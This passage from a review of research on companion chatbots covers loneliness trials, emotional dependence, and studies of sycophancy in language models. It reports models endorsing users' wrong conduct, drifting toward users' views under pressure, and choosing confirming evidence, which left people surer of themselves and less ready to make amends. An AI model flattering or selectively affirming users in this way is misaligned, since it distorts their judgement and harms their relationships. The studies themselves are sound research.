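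*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) comes closer to such an experiment, though it varied empathy, which is broader than mirroring. For six weeks, people used either a more or a less empathetic version of a chatbot that coached them to be more physically active. The paper reports that empathy did not consistently change what people thought of the chatbot, though their opinion improved slightly with repeated use. Differences in step counts weren't statistically significant. Eighteen participants dropped out, and a fitness coach gives people less reason to become attached than a companion does. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that adding kind words always strengthens the bond.

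### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of similar length, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional one. They also randomly assigned each participant to personal topics such as their most treasured memory, practical topics such as budgeting, or no set topic. This made nine groups, each with about 109 people by the end.

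The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In a revised version of the paper, Fang and colleagues report that the assigned conditions had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

Earlier results had seemed more favourable to voice. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. This adjustment can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the type of chatbot may affect how long people use it. Suppose an engaging voice keeps even mildly lonely people talking for an hour, but only very lonely people talk to a distant voice for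 that long. Among those who talk for an hour, users of the engaging voice will be less lonely, even if neither voice has affected anyone's loneliness.

Participants who spent the most time with ChatGPT socialised less and reported more dependence. But participants chose how long to use it, and those who were lonelier at the start tended to have more emotional conversations, so loneliness may explain both the heavy use and the worse outcomes. Overall, participants were less lonely after four weeks but also socialised less. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether these changes would have happened without one.

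Several things could explain why this trial found no effect when the British one did. This trial had about 330 people for each type of chatbot, compared with about 800 on each side of the British comparison, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Only 981 of the 2,539 people it recruited completed it. It also measured mirroring without varying it, and the engaging voice may not have been very engaging. When Phang and colleagues used another AI model to look for emotional behaviour in the chatbot's messages, including mirroring and pet names, they found more of it in text conversations than in either kind of voice conversation.

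### Whether companions relieve loneliness

The British trial found no significant benefit to emotional or social health that might make attachment to a relationship-seeking chatbot less worrying. People felt 2.53 points more positive after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but this advantage shrank over the month. The difference in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05. That range excludes even an effect of 0.1, half of what researchers conventionally call small. The difference in social health, based on loneliness and social contact, was 0.04 and not significant.

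Emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones did, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations probably did no direct harm, because people who had them were in about the same state as people who had talked to a chatbot only once, while those who discussed politics were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something better for them. Participants did not join the longer and shorter studies at random, so this interpretation is tentative.

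In experiments, people tend to be less lonely soon after talking to an AI companion. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and his team had people talk to a companion over a week and found that it eased their loneliness in the short term. Those who sent more messages had a slightly larger drop, though people who already felt better may have written more. The team also examined whether feeling heard explained the relief. Mirroring might well help people feel heard, but these experiments tested a companion as a whole and didn't isolate the effect of mirroring.

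The benefit is harder to find over longer periods. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on their social health, and it wasn't especially habit-forming. Among those who answered the follow-up survey, 22% had continued with the chatbot after the study, compared with 62% for the word games. People who download a companion because they want one would presumably be more likely to keep using it than these volunteers.

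Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and their colleagues had first-year college students text either a highly supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen peer every day. The experiment's abstract appears in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only texting a person significantly reduced loneliness, according to 404 Media. The peer may have helped by being a good correspondent, or by being a new acquaintance in an unfamiliar place, which a chatbot could not become through a change of tone.

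The largest experiment suggests that regular chatbot conversations can make people lonelier. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes the experiment, which was reported in a working paper from the economic research network CESifo. Half of the 12,365 French participants had personal conversations with AI chatbots over 28 days, while the rest lived as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ended up lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suspects that some conversations reinforced grievances or prolonged brooding. Mirroring could plausibly do that, but the experiment only compared people who had the conversations with people who didn't, so it did not isolate the effect of mirroring. Osmonbekov also gives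 no effect sizes, and in a sample this large even tiny differences can be statistically significant.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because a person can feel better after half an hour with a chatbot and still lose out if that time replaces a phone call to a friend. The French trial is the only one here that both lasted a month and compared chatbot conversations with people's normal lives, so it is the best able to detect such a loss.

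### What people do outside experiments

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times in a year. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people whose social use of chatbots increased tended to become lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

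A single question is a noisy measure, though it may detect passing loneliness that the broader measure misses. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. They tested two measures and two directions of influence, which gave them several chances to find a significant result. Their data fit a cycle in which lonely people seek out chatbots and then become a little lonelier, but the evidence that they become lonelier is weaker.

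Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported well-being about half a standard deviation lower than other users did. The gap was wider among those who used the chatbots intensively or disclosed more about themselves. Overall, though, more intensive users had higher well-being.

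Self-disclosure could be harmful if people confide in a chatbot instead of in someone who could help. But people also have more to disclose when their lives are going badly, and a survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. The British trial offers a rough comparison because it randomly assigned people to emotional conversations, which increased self-disclosure. Emotional health was only 0.06 standard deviations lower as a result, about an eighth of the gap in the Character.AI survey. The two studies used different measures, and the 237 Character.AI users who shared their chats had exchanged nearly 2,000 messages each on average. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the gap reflects who seeks companionship from a chatbot.

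Zhang and colleagues also found that surveys can easily miss companionship. Only 11.8% of users chose it as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Some of these conversations were scenes in a story, where an affectionate line may have meant little to the user who wrote it.

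### Who seems more at risk

Lonely people are more likely to turn to chatbots for company, but it is less certain that chatbots affect them differently. Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship and disclosed more to it. They found no evidence that the link between using it for companionship and lower well-being was stronger for these people, although the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) implies that people with few friends are the ones who suffer.

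Users' expectations may matter as much as their loneliness. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already used AI companions talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Someone deeply involved with one chatbot may therefore quickly form a similar relationship with another, even a fairly plain one. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* reports a Chinese survey of 666 companion users, in which those who saw their chatbot as more humanlike also reported more problematic dependence. But dependence might also make a chatbot seem more human.

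Strong reactions seem to be concentrated in a small group, which averages can hide. Phang and colleagues analysed the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most rarely or never showed signs such as seeking support or expressing affection, but a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average rise of six points in separation distress could come from nearly everyone feeling slightly sadder or from a minority feeling much sadder.

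The evidence is weakest for teenagers, the group that causes the most concern. Kirk and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Folk and Dunn all studied adults. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) collected 3,930 Reddit posts that were probably by or about teenagers. The posts described comfort and practice for difficult conversations, but also dependence, neglected schoolwork and chatbots taking the place of friends. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt or grief. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse and used an AI model to guess the writers' ages, so the posts cannot show how common these experiences are among teenagers.

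Nguyen and colleagues describe the lawsuit *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide. A lawsuit can't establish how often chatbots contribute to such deaths, and trials that exclude children and measure average changes over a month can't rule out that they do.

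Results for older adults are more encouraging, but the study designs are weak. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older people used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Without a comparison group, such a decline could have other causes. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. After adjustment for health, household and other circumstances, those who used AI for company scored 1.175 points lower on a loneliness scale that usually runs from 3 to 9. The difference was 1.610 points among people with relatively few social ties and 0.671 among those with relatively many.

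Among the 168 who used AI for company, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier, by 0.752 points for each point on the dependence scale. A widower who chats to an AI while his daughter is at work may be less lonely as a result, but one who can't get through the evening without it may be lonelier than his reported daily use would suggest. The survey can't show whether the dependence or the loneliness came first.

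## Whether affirmation changes how people judge their own conduct

People who confide in a chatbot tell it about their quarrels, and its replies may affect their judgement as well as their mood. A user who has screamed at their sister and is still furious has to decide whether to apologise. A friend might ask what the sister had done, or how she looked afterwards. If a chatbot only shares the anger, the user may become more certain they were right without having considered anything new.

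The worry is about moral deliberation, which means weighing reasons, including those of other people affected, before judging what is right. The argument that mirroring narrows it has four premises:

1. A chatbot that matches a user's feeling about an act tends to slide into endorsing the act.
2. A reply that endorses the act tends to leave out the other person's side.
3. Such replies change how users judge their own conduct.
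4. With repeated use, chatbots take the place of people who would object.

The main experiments varied whether a chatbot endorsed what people had done, not whether it mirrored their feelings. The results apply to mirroring only if matching people's feelings leads a chatbot to endorse their actions. The last premise concerns people's social lives over months or years, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

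### From sharing a feeling to approving of an act

Anger usually includes a judgement that someone did wrong. A chatbot that answers the furious user with "Argh, how maddening" has come close to blaming the sister. If the user then writes "She was out of line, wasn't she?", disagreeing would be awkward. But a friend can share someone's sorrow over a death without blaming anybody. Moving from mirroring a feeling to affirming a judgement is therefore most plausible for anger, which the companion chatbots in the Reddit screenshots mirrored only weakly.

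Other evidence is mixed on whether warmth leads models to endorse what users say. Training models to be warm made them agree with false beliefs more often. But in GPT-5.6's replies to upset Reddit users, comfort and endorsement were almost unrelated. Those were only single replies, however, and a real user can keep pressing for endorsement.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested models over longer conversations. In its main example, a team lead is frustrated with a colleague who missed a deadline, suspects the delay was deliberate and wants help drafting a complaint. A good reply acknowledges the frustration but points out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. If the team lead then writes, "I need you to take my side," and the model calls the delay deliberate, it has given in to pressure, since it has learned nothing new. If the team lead instead shares a message in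 which the colleague admits the delay was deliberate, the model should change its view.

The researchers tested eight models on 500 scenarios, in each of which another AI model played a user and sent five messages. They scored sycophancy separately from how well a model acknowledged the user's feelings, so that sympathy did not count as sycophancy. Under sustained pressure, the models tended either to drift towards the user's view or, when instructed to put accuracy first, to become cold.

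The drift is consistent with a slide from mirroring to endorsement, but the simulated users insisted on a conclusion as well as expressing feelings, and that insistence may have caused most of the drift. The scenarios are also harder than ordinary chats. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each and, when a test model failed on only one, kept that one. They scored acknowledgement of feelings, which is closer to validation than to mirroring. The step from mirroring to endorsement therefore remains plausible but largely untested.

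### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often 11 language models endorsed users' actions. They gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, on average.

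Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats this as "49 percent more likely", but the figure appears to be a gap in percentage points. The preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title gives the counts for the advice questions. Among human answers that clearly approved or disapproved of what the person had done, 39% approved, compared with an average of about 87% for the models. The models therefore approved more than twice as often, a gap of 48 points.

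Most answers took no explicit position, and the researchers left these out of their main measure. Putting them back shows where the gap comes from:

| Answers to requests for advice | Humans | Range across the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly approved of the action | 12% | 11% to 40% |
| Explicitly disapproved | 19% | 2% to 7% |
| Did neither | 68% | 57% to 86% |

Averaged across the models, explicit approval was about twice as common in the chatbots' advice as in the human answers, and explicit disapproval was about a sixth as common.

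The models sided with the writer in 51% of forum posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch in a park without bins. A human commenter explained that such parks expect visitors to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". The human approval rate for these posts is 0% only because the researchers selected posts where the community had ruled against the writer. Individual readers would surely have disagreed with some of those verdicts, so the 51% overstates how much more lenient the models are than a typical person.

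Researchers also disagree about which humans to compare chatbots with. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) accepted that affirming replies affect people but questioned the method. The main objection, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), is that highly rated online comments and expert advice may not resemble ordinary social life, where people also flatter one another. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. They had used strangers with no stake in the conflict because many people treat chatbots as neutral outsiders. Judgements from paid online participants gave similar results. Cheng and colleagues left open whether friends would side with the user as often as chatbots do.

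The comparison with friends matters most for companion AI, because people choose a companion as a friend or partner. Friends often take sides, so a chatbot that backs its user as loyally as a good friend would is arguably filling the role it was chosen for. But when a user is furious with their sister, a friend may also know the sister and have to see them both again. The friend therefore has a reason to mention her side that a chatbot lacks.

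Cheng and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025, and the newest was GPT-5, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

### What approval does to people's view of themselves

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, to test whether endorsement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum. In one such conflict, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and cries for the rest of the holiday. Participants read an AI-written reply that judged them right or wrong, then rated the conduct as if it were their own.

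In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own in eight rounds of live chat with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers looked for ambiguous cases, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. They had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table shows the difference between people who received approval and those who received disapproval, in points on scales from 1 to 7. The percentages express each difference as a share of the disapproval group's average rating.

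| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (−28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (−21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three questions, about apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing oneself. The 10% drop in the live chat is a drop of half a point on the scale, not a 10% drop in the number of people who intended to apologise. The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, perhaps because people already had firm views of their own quarrels or knew details that a chatbot couldn't know.

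The researchers also had people in the imagined conflicts write a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Writing a message is closer to actual behaviour than giving a rating. However, the researchers asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which encouraged them to repeat the verdict they had just read. Apologising also had no real consequences, because the other person was imaginary.

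A friendly style made no detectable difference to either judgement. In the first experiment, half of the replies were machine-like, and half had the same content in the manner of a close friend, with phrases like "Hey there" and "I'm here for you". The estimated effect of the friendly style on feeling in the right was 0.15 points (confidence interval −0.16 to 0.47), compared with about two points for approval. Telling people that a human had written the reply didn't change the effect of approval either, although they trusted the supposed human more.

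In the live chat, both versions of the chatbot were instructed to be polite and empathic and to acknowledge the user's feelings where appropriate. So the possible harm to people's willingness to make amends came from the chatbot endorsing what they did, not from its kindness. The result also slightly weakens the first premise, because it shows that a model can acknowledge someone's feelings while telling them they were wrong.

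None of this quite tests mirroring. A friendly greeting like "Hey there" doesn't express the user's emotion, and people reading about an imaginary Christmas may have had little emotion to mirror. A chatbot that sounds hurt on behalf of someone who really is hurt might have an effect that a greeting doesn't.

People who received the approving replies rated them 9% to 15% better and said they were more likely to come back with similar questions. But there may be a limit to how much approval people want. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had 1,003 participants judge replies at five levels, from openly critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence rose at first and then fell as replies became more flattering. Replies that agreed more were also friendlier, so the study can't show which of the two caused the fall.

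### What approving replies leave out

In the live chats, fewer than 10% of the approving chatbot's messages raised the other person's point of view. The disapproving chatbot raised it much more often and also mentioned the other person more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the approving chatbot's omission of this point of view could help explain why approval made people less willing to repair the relationship.

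The instructions probably explain much of the omission, since a model told that the user did nothing wrong is unlikely to bring up the partner who felt deceived. Still, the approving chatbot was not unrealistic. When given the same conversations, ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the approving chatbot's than to the disapproving one's.

A chatbot can describe another person's feelings sympathetically and still give them no weight in judging what the user did. The approving reply to the pregnancy story mentioned the sister-in-law's recent loss and described her distress as normal. It presented her grief as something the man should understand, but not as a reason why he should have waited to share the news.

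Cheng and colleagues didn't test separately whether leaving out the other person's view matters, so its own effect is unknown. An experiment could have every chatbot approve of the act but only half explain in detail how the other person might see it. If people in both groups were equally unwilling to apologise, the approval would be what affected them, and prompting chatbots to mention the other side would do little good.

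### A chatbot that takes no side

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so they can't tell which of the two changed people's minds. In the live chat, people's average rating of their own conduct works out at about 5.2 with the approving chatbot and 4.2 with the disapproving one. If people would have given themselves 5.2 without talking to anyone, approval had no effect and disapproval accounts for the whole difference. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and they found that readers often took supposedly neutral replies as mild approval.

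The people who became readier to apologise also may not have been better off. The researchers had sought out conflicts in which either side might have a case, so some participants who left the disapproving chatbot intending to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. If so, the chatbot distorted their judgement too, by making them feel guilty without good reason.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 1,099 people that compared a single conversation with a chatbot that affirmed the user's views to a single conversation with a neutral one. The neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a second pass by the model removed any remaining approval from its replies. The affirming chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a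 conflict more or reduce their perspective-taking.

This is the best evidence against the claim that affirmation narrows moral deliberation, since considering another person's perspective is a large part of deliberating. But the researchers describe the study only briefly and give no effect sizes in the main text, so a small effect remains possible. They also measured different things from Cheng and colleagues. The furious user could decide that screaming was justified without blaming the sister any more than before, or could understand why she is upset and still not intend to apologise.

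A longer experiment by the same team fits the suspicion that criticism explains much of the gap. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. For three weeks, participants discussed personal decisions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. People with the affirming chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. Affirmation also made no detectable difference to intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be mistaken (d = 0.01 compared with the neutral chatbot).

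Affirmation could still affect what people do. Participants were more inclined to act on advice from the affirming chatbot than from the neutral one, and Ibrahim and colleagues found the affirming chatbot's advice less considerate of others and more focused on the user. Someone might therefore follow a selfish suggestion without becoming more certain that it is right.

### When support improves moral reasoning

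In one group experiment, a supportive AI seems to have helped people reason. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2026), 217 university students spent ten minutes in groups of three discussing whether to program a self-driving car to sacrifice its passenger, hit ten pedestrians or leave the outcome to chance. In some groups the third member was secretly GPT-5, playing either a supportive teammate who sought consensus or a contrarian who questioned people's assumptions. Most students didn't realise they had been talking to an AI.

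The researchers measured reasoning by the share of a person's claims that came with a reason or a qualification. For example, "The car should swerve because ten people would die, unless the passenger is a child" has both. The average share was 0.86 in groups with a supportive AI, 0.77 in groups with a contrarian AI and 0.76 in groups of three humans. The difference between the supportive AI groups and the human groups was statistically significant but imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.18 after adjusting for differences between groups.

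People may explain themselves more fully when they don't expect to be attacked, and the same could be true of users who confide in a companion AI. A user who feels safe may admit that they started a quarrel, which they might not do if they expected harsh criticism.

The comparison is limited because the supportive teammate encouraged agreement within a group but didn't tell anyone that their past behaviour was fine. The students were also discussing a dilemma about a hypothetical car, so they had no reputation to protect, and they had at least one other human to disagree with. Companion users are often alone with the chatbot, and the question is usually whether they themselves behaved badly.

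The supportive AI did not improve every aspect of the discussion. Groups with either AI moved between moral themes less than the human groups did, which could mean that they were more focused or that they explored fewer ideas. The contrarian AI seems to have slightly broadened the range of moral considerations. About a fifth of participants changed their decision after the discussion, with no significant difference between the groups. A supportive chatbot may therefore help people give more reasons for their views without helping them consider a wider range of views.

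### Why agreement can persuade a reasonable person

Affirmation can mislead reasonable people as well as vain ones if they misjudge how readily a chatbot agrees. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, agreement is weaker evidence that someone is right if the chatbot would probably have agreed anyway. A person who underestimates how readily it agrees will therefore give its agreement too much weight.

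Suppose the furious user thinks there is a 0.6 probability that they were in the right. They ask a friend who knows them well. When the user is in the right, this friend says so 80% of the time. When the user is in the wrong, the friend still says they were right 30% of the time, out of loyalty. If the friend says they were right, the new probability is:

P(right, given that the friend agrees) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80

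The friend's agreement is informative because the friend might have disagreed. Disagreement would have brought the probability down to 0.30.

Now suppose the user asks a chatbot that always agrees. It would have said the same thing whether the user was right or wrong:

P(right, given that the chatbot agrees) = (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.60

The user has learned nothing, so their confidence should not change. But a user who treats the chatbot's answer like the friend's will raise their confidence to 0.80. If they ask twice more and treat each answer as an independent opinion, their confidence will rise to 0.91 and then 0.97.

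Actual chatbots are somewhere in between. Suppose one approves of 90% of users who were in the right and 51% of those in the wrong, the rate Cheng and colleagues found on the forum posts. Its approval should raise the user's probability of having been in the right from 0.60 to about 0.73, which makes it evidence, but weaker evidence than the friend's approval.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, apply similar reasoning to chatbots that choose evidence to suit the user. In their model, a person has some initial evidence, d₀, picks a hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot responds with new evidence, d₁, of the kind one would expect if that hypothesis were true. The person takes d₁ for an unbiased sample of the world and updates. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over everyone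 who does this, belief in any hypothesis h stays where it started:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

In the quarrel example, suppose 100 people each give themselves a 0.6 chance of having been in the right. Sixty tell the chatbot that they were right and 40 that they were wrong. The chatbot gives a favourable consideration to 80% of the first group (48 people) and 30% of the second (12 people). Those 60 people raise their estimates to 0.80, and the other 40 lower theirs to 0.30. The average estimate is still (60 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.30) / 100 = 0.60.

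The group as a whole has got no closer to the truth, but individuals' beliefs have changed. If the chatbot keeps choosing evidence to fit what each person first told it, the 60 who said they were right and the 40 who said they were wrong all become more certain, whatever actually happened. An unbiased source of evidence would have led both groups towards the same answer.

So a guilt-ridden user could become surer of their guilt. Cheng and colleagues have a different sort of flattery in mind. They also call a model sycophantic if it replies "You did what's right for you" when someone says "I think I did something wrong". Such replies would lead both groups to think well of themselves. The mathematics can therefore explain how people become surer of the views they bring to a chatbot, but a general drift towards self-approval requires a chatbot that flatters people even when they criticise themselves.

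Batista and Griffiths tested their model with a number game. They told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 follows a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Someone who guesses "going up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel that the guess was confirmed, although the sequence fits the real rule just as well.

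| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions (default behaviour) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Both left nearly everyone wrong and slightly more confident. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the answer, but they knew they hadn't found it. That group's advantage may be slightly overstated, because 16% of its members gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

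A fifth group used a chatbot that praised their thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so the praise did no obvious harm beyond that of the default chatbot. As in the pregnancy story, the content of the replies seems to have mattered more than their tone.

A quarrel with a sister has no hidden rule to discover, and people care more about it than about a number puzzle. Batista and Griffiths say the effect could be weaker or stronger for deeply held beliefs. The parallel is closest when a chatbot selects true points that suit the user. It may remind the furious user that they had slept badly and that the sister also has a temper. Both remarks may be accurate, but a user who assumes the chatbot would also have mentioned anything in the sister's favor will think the account is more complete than it is.

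In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on labels, approval had a larger effect on people who thought the source of the reply was objective. This fits the Bayesian account well, since agreement should count for more when it seems to come from an impartial judge. But the account also implies that people who know they are talking to a flatterer should discount what it tells them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong. People who read it trusted the chatbot less but felt just as much in the right. Affirmation presumably works partly through something other than evidence, such as the relief of feeling understood. If so, mirroring could still influence people's judgement in a way that the experiments on endorsement would miss.

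## Whether companion chatbots reduce exposure to other people's values

A flattering reply does less harm if somebody else soon disagrees with it. If a chatbot tells the furious user that screaming was justified, their mother may still tell them that no quarrel is worth losing a sister over. The last premise of the argument about moral deliberation is that chatbots gradually replace people like the mother. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which one in three had chosen an AI companion over a real person for serious conversations. The survey doesn't show whether those real people would have disagreed with the teenagers.

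### Meeting a view and having to answer someone who holds it

Exposure to competing values means encountering people or arguments that rank values differently from you. A furious user may put fairness first, while their mother may put peace in the family above being right. The user could encounter her view in a novel, or in a chatbot's remark that some people apologise whoever was at fault. The mother herself is harder to answer, because she can ask why fairness matters so much today when the user forgot their sister's birthday last month. The mother may find the answer weak, and she may stay upset whatever the user decides.

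A chatbot can easily present an unfamiliar view, and it can imitate some of the mother's questioning if a developer instructs it to. *Filter Babel* (2026), a paper on communication through AI, considers whether disagreement designed into a chatbot could help people develop as real disagreement does. Designers could adjust the amount, so someone who finds ordinary disagreement overwhelming could start with a little and face more as they became more resilient. But the paper questions whether designed discomfort can reproduce an encounter with someone who has a will of their own and can affect your life whether you like it or not. The mother remains part of the user's life after a disagreement, whereas the user can close the app on a disapproving chatbot.

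When a chatbot disagrees with a user, there is also no one to answer for the disagreement. If a friend starts to condemn something she used to approve of, you can ask her why and remind her what she said before. A company can make a chatbot stricter or more permissive overnight, and *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power* argues that users cannot hold anyone to account for such changes within the relationship.

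### The argument that moral skill needs friction

Automation in the twentieth century lowered the value of what machinists and artisans knew. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that communications technology could similarly erode people's moral skills. Green defines moral deskilling in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling* as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice.

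*Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* lists what Vallor thinks people need to acquire such skills: good examples to follow, social norms that support good practice, the motivation to behave well, enough intellectual and emotional capacity, and repeated feedback so that they can learn from failure. An agreeable chatbot seems least able to provide the feedback. The furious user might first apologize by saying "I'm sorry, but you started it". The sister's face would show at once what was wrong with that, but a chatbot playing her might simply accept it.

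Some users want a companion chatbot because it spares them exposure to other people's values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) quotes one who complains that "People come with baggage, attitude, ego." It suggests that users may get used to only as much friction as they find comfortable. The concern is greater for children and teenagers, who learn partly from how others respond to them. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, warns that a companion that always agrees, or that tolerates rejection without consequence, gives them less practice at handling conflict and making up afterwards.

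*Against frictionless AI* makes the related argument that loneliness, like hunger, is unpleasant but prompts people to act. They accept an invitation they would normally decline, or have a difficult conversation they had been avoiding. A chatbot that eases the feeling could remove that prompt. The longer trials found little lasting relief from loneliness, so chatbots may not remove it for long. But an hour's relief could still stop someone from ringing a friend that evening.

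These arguments rest mainly on a comparison with other skills, not on measurements of companion users' moral abilities. Friction also doesn't always teach anything useful. A brother who mocks every apology teaches people to stop apologising. Vallor thinks that technology could improve moral skills as well as erode them, though she doubts that market and cultural forces favour improvement. The arguments also hold only if chatbots replace practice with other people, which doesn't follow from chatbots being easier to deal with. Somebody who complains to a chatbot for half an hour before a shift in a busy restaurant kitchen will still get plenty of that practice.

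de Alencar (2025), in *AI Emotional Dependency and the Quiet Erosion of Democratic Life*, extends the argument to politics. Democracy requires people to live with others who disagree with them, and de Alencar fears that users of AI companions will lose the ability because a companion never contradicts them. "Never" is too strong. Even on forum posts where the community had ruled against the writer, the models that Cheng and colleagues tested took the writer's side only about half the time.

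### People with nobody safe to tell, and friends who flatter

Some people have good reason to avoid the values around them. A gay teenager whose parents would throw him out, for example, has little to gain from debating his sexuality with them. Namvarpour and colleagues found posts from teenagers who turned to AI when no human support was available. One poster had practised romantic conversations with a chatbot, which helped them find the courage to tell a crush how they felt. But another poster got most of what they wanted from the chatbot, and real people now struggled to meet their expectations.

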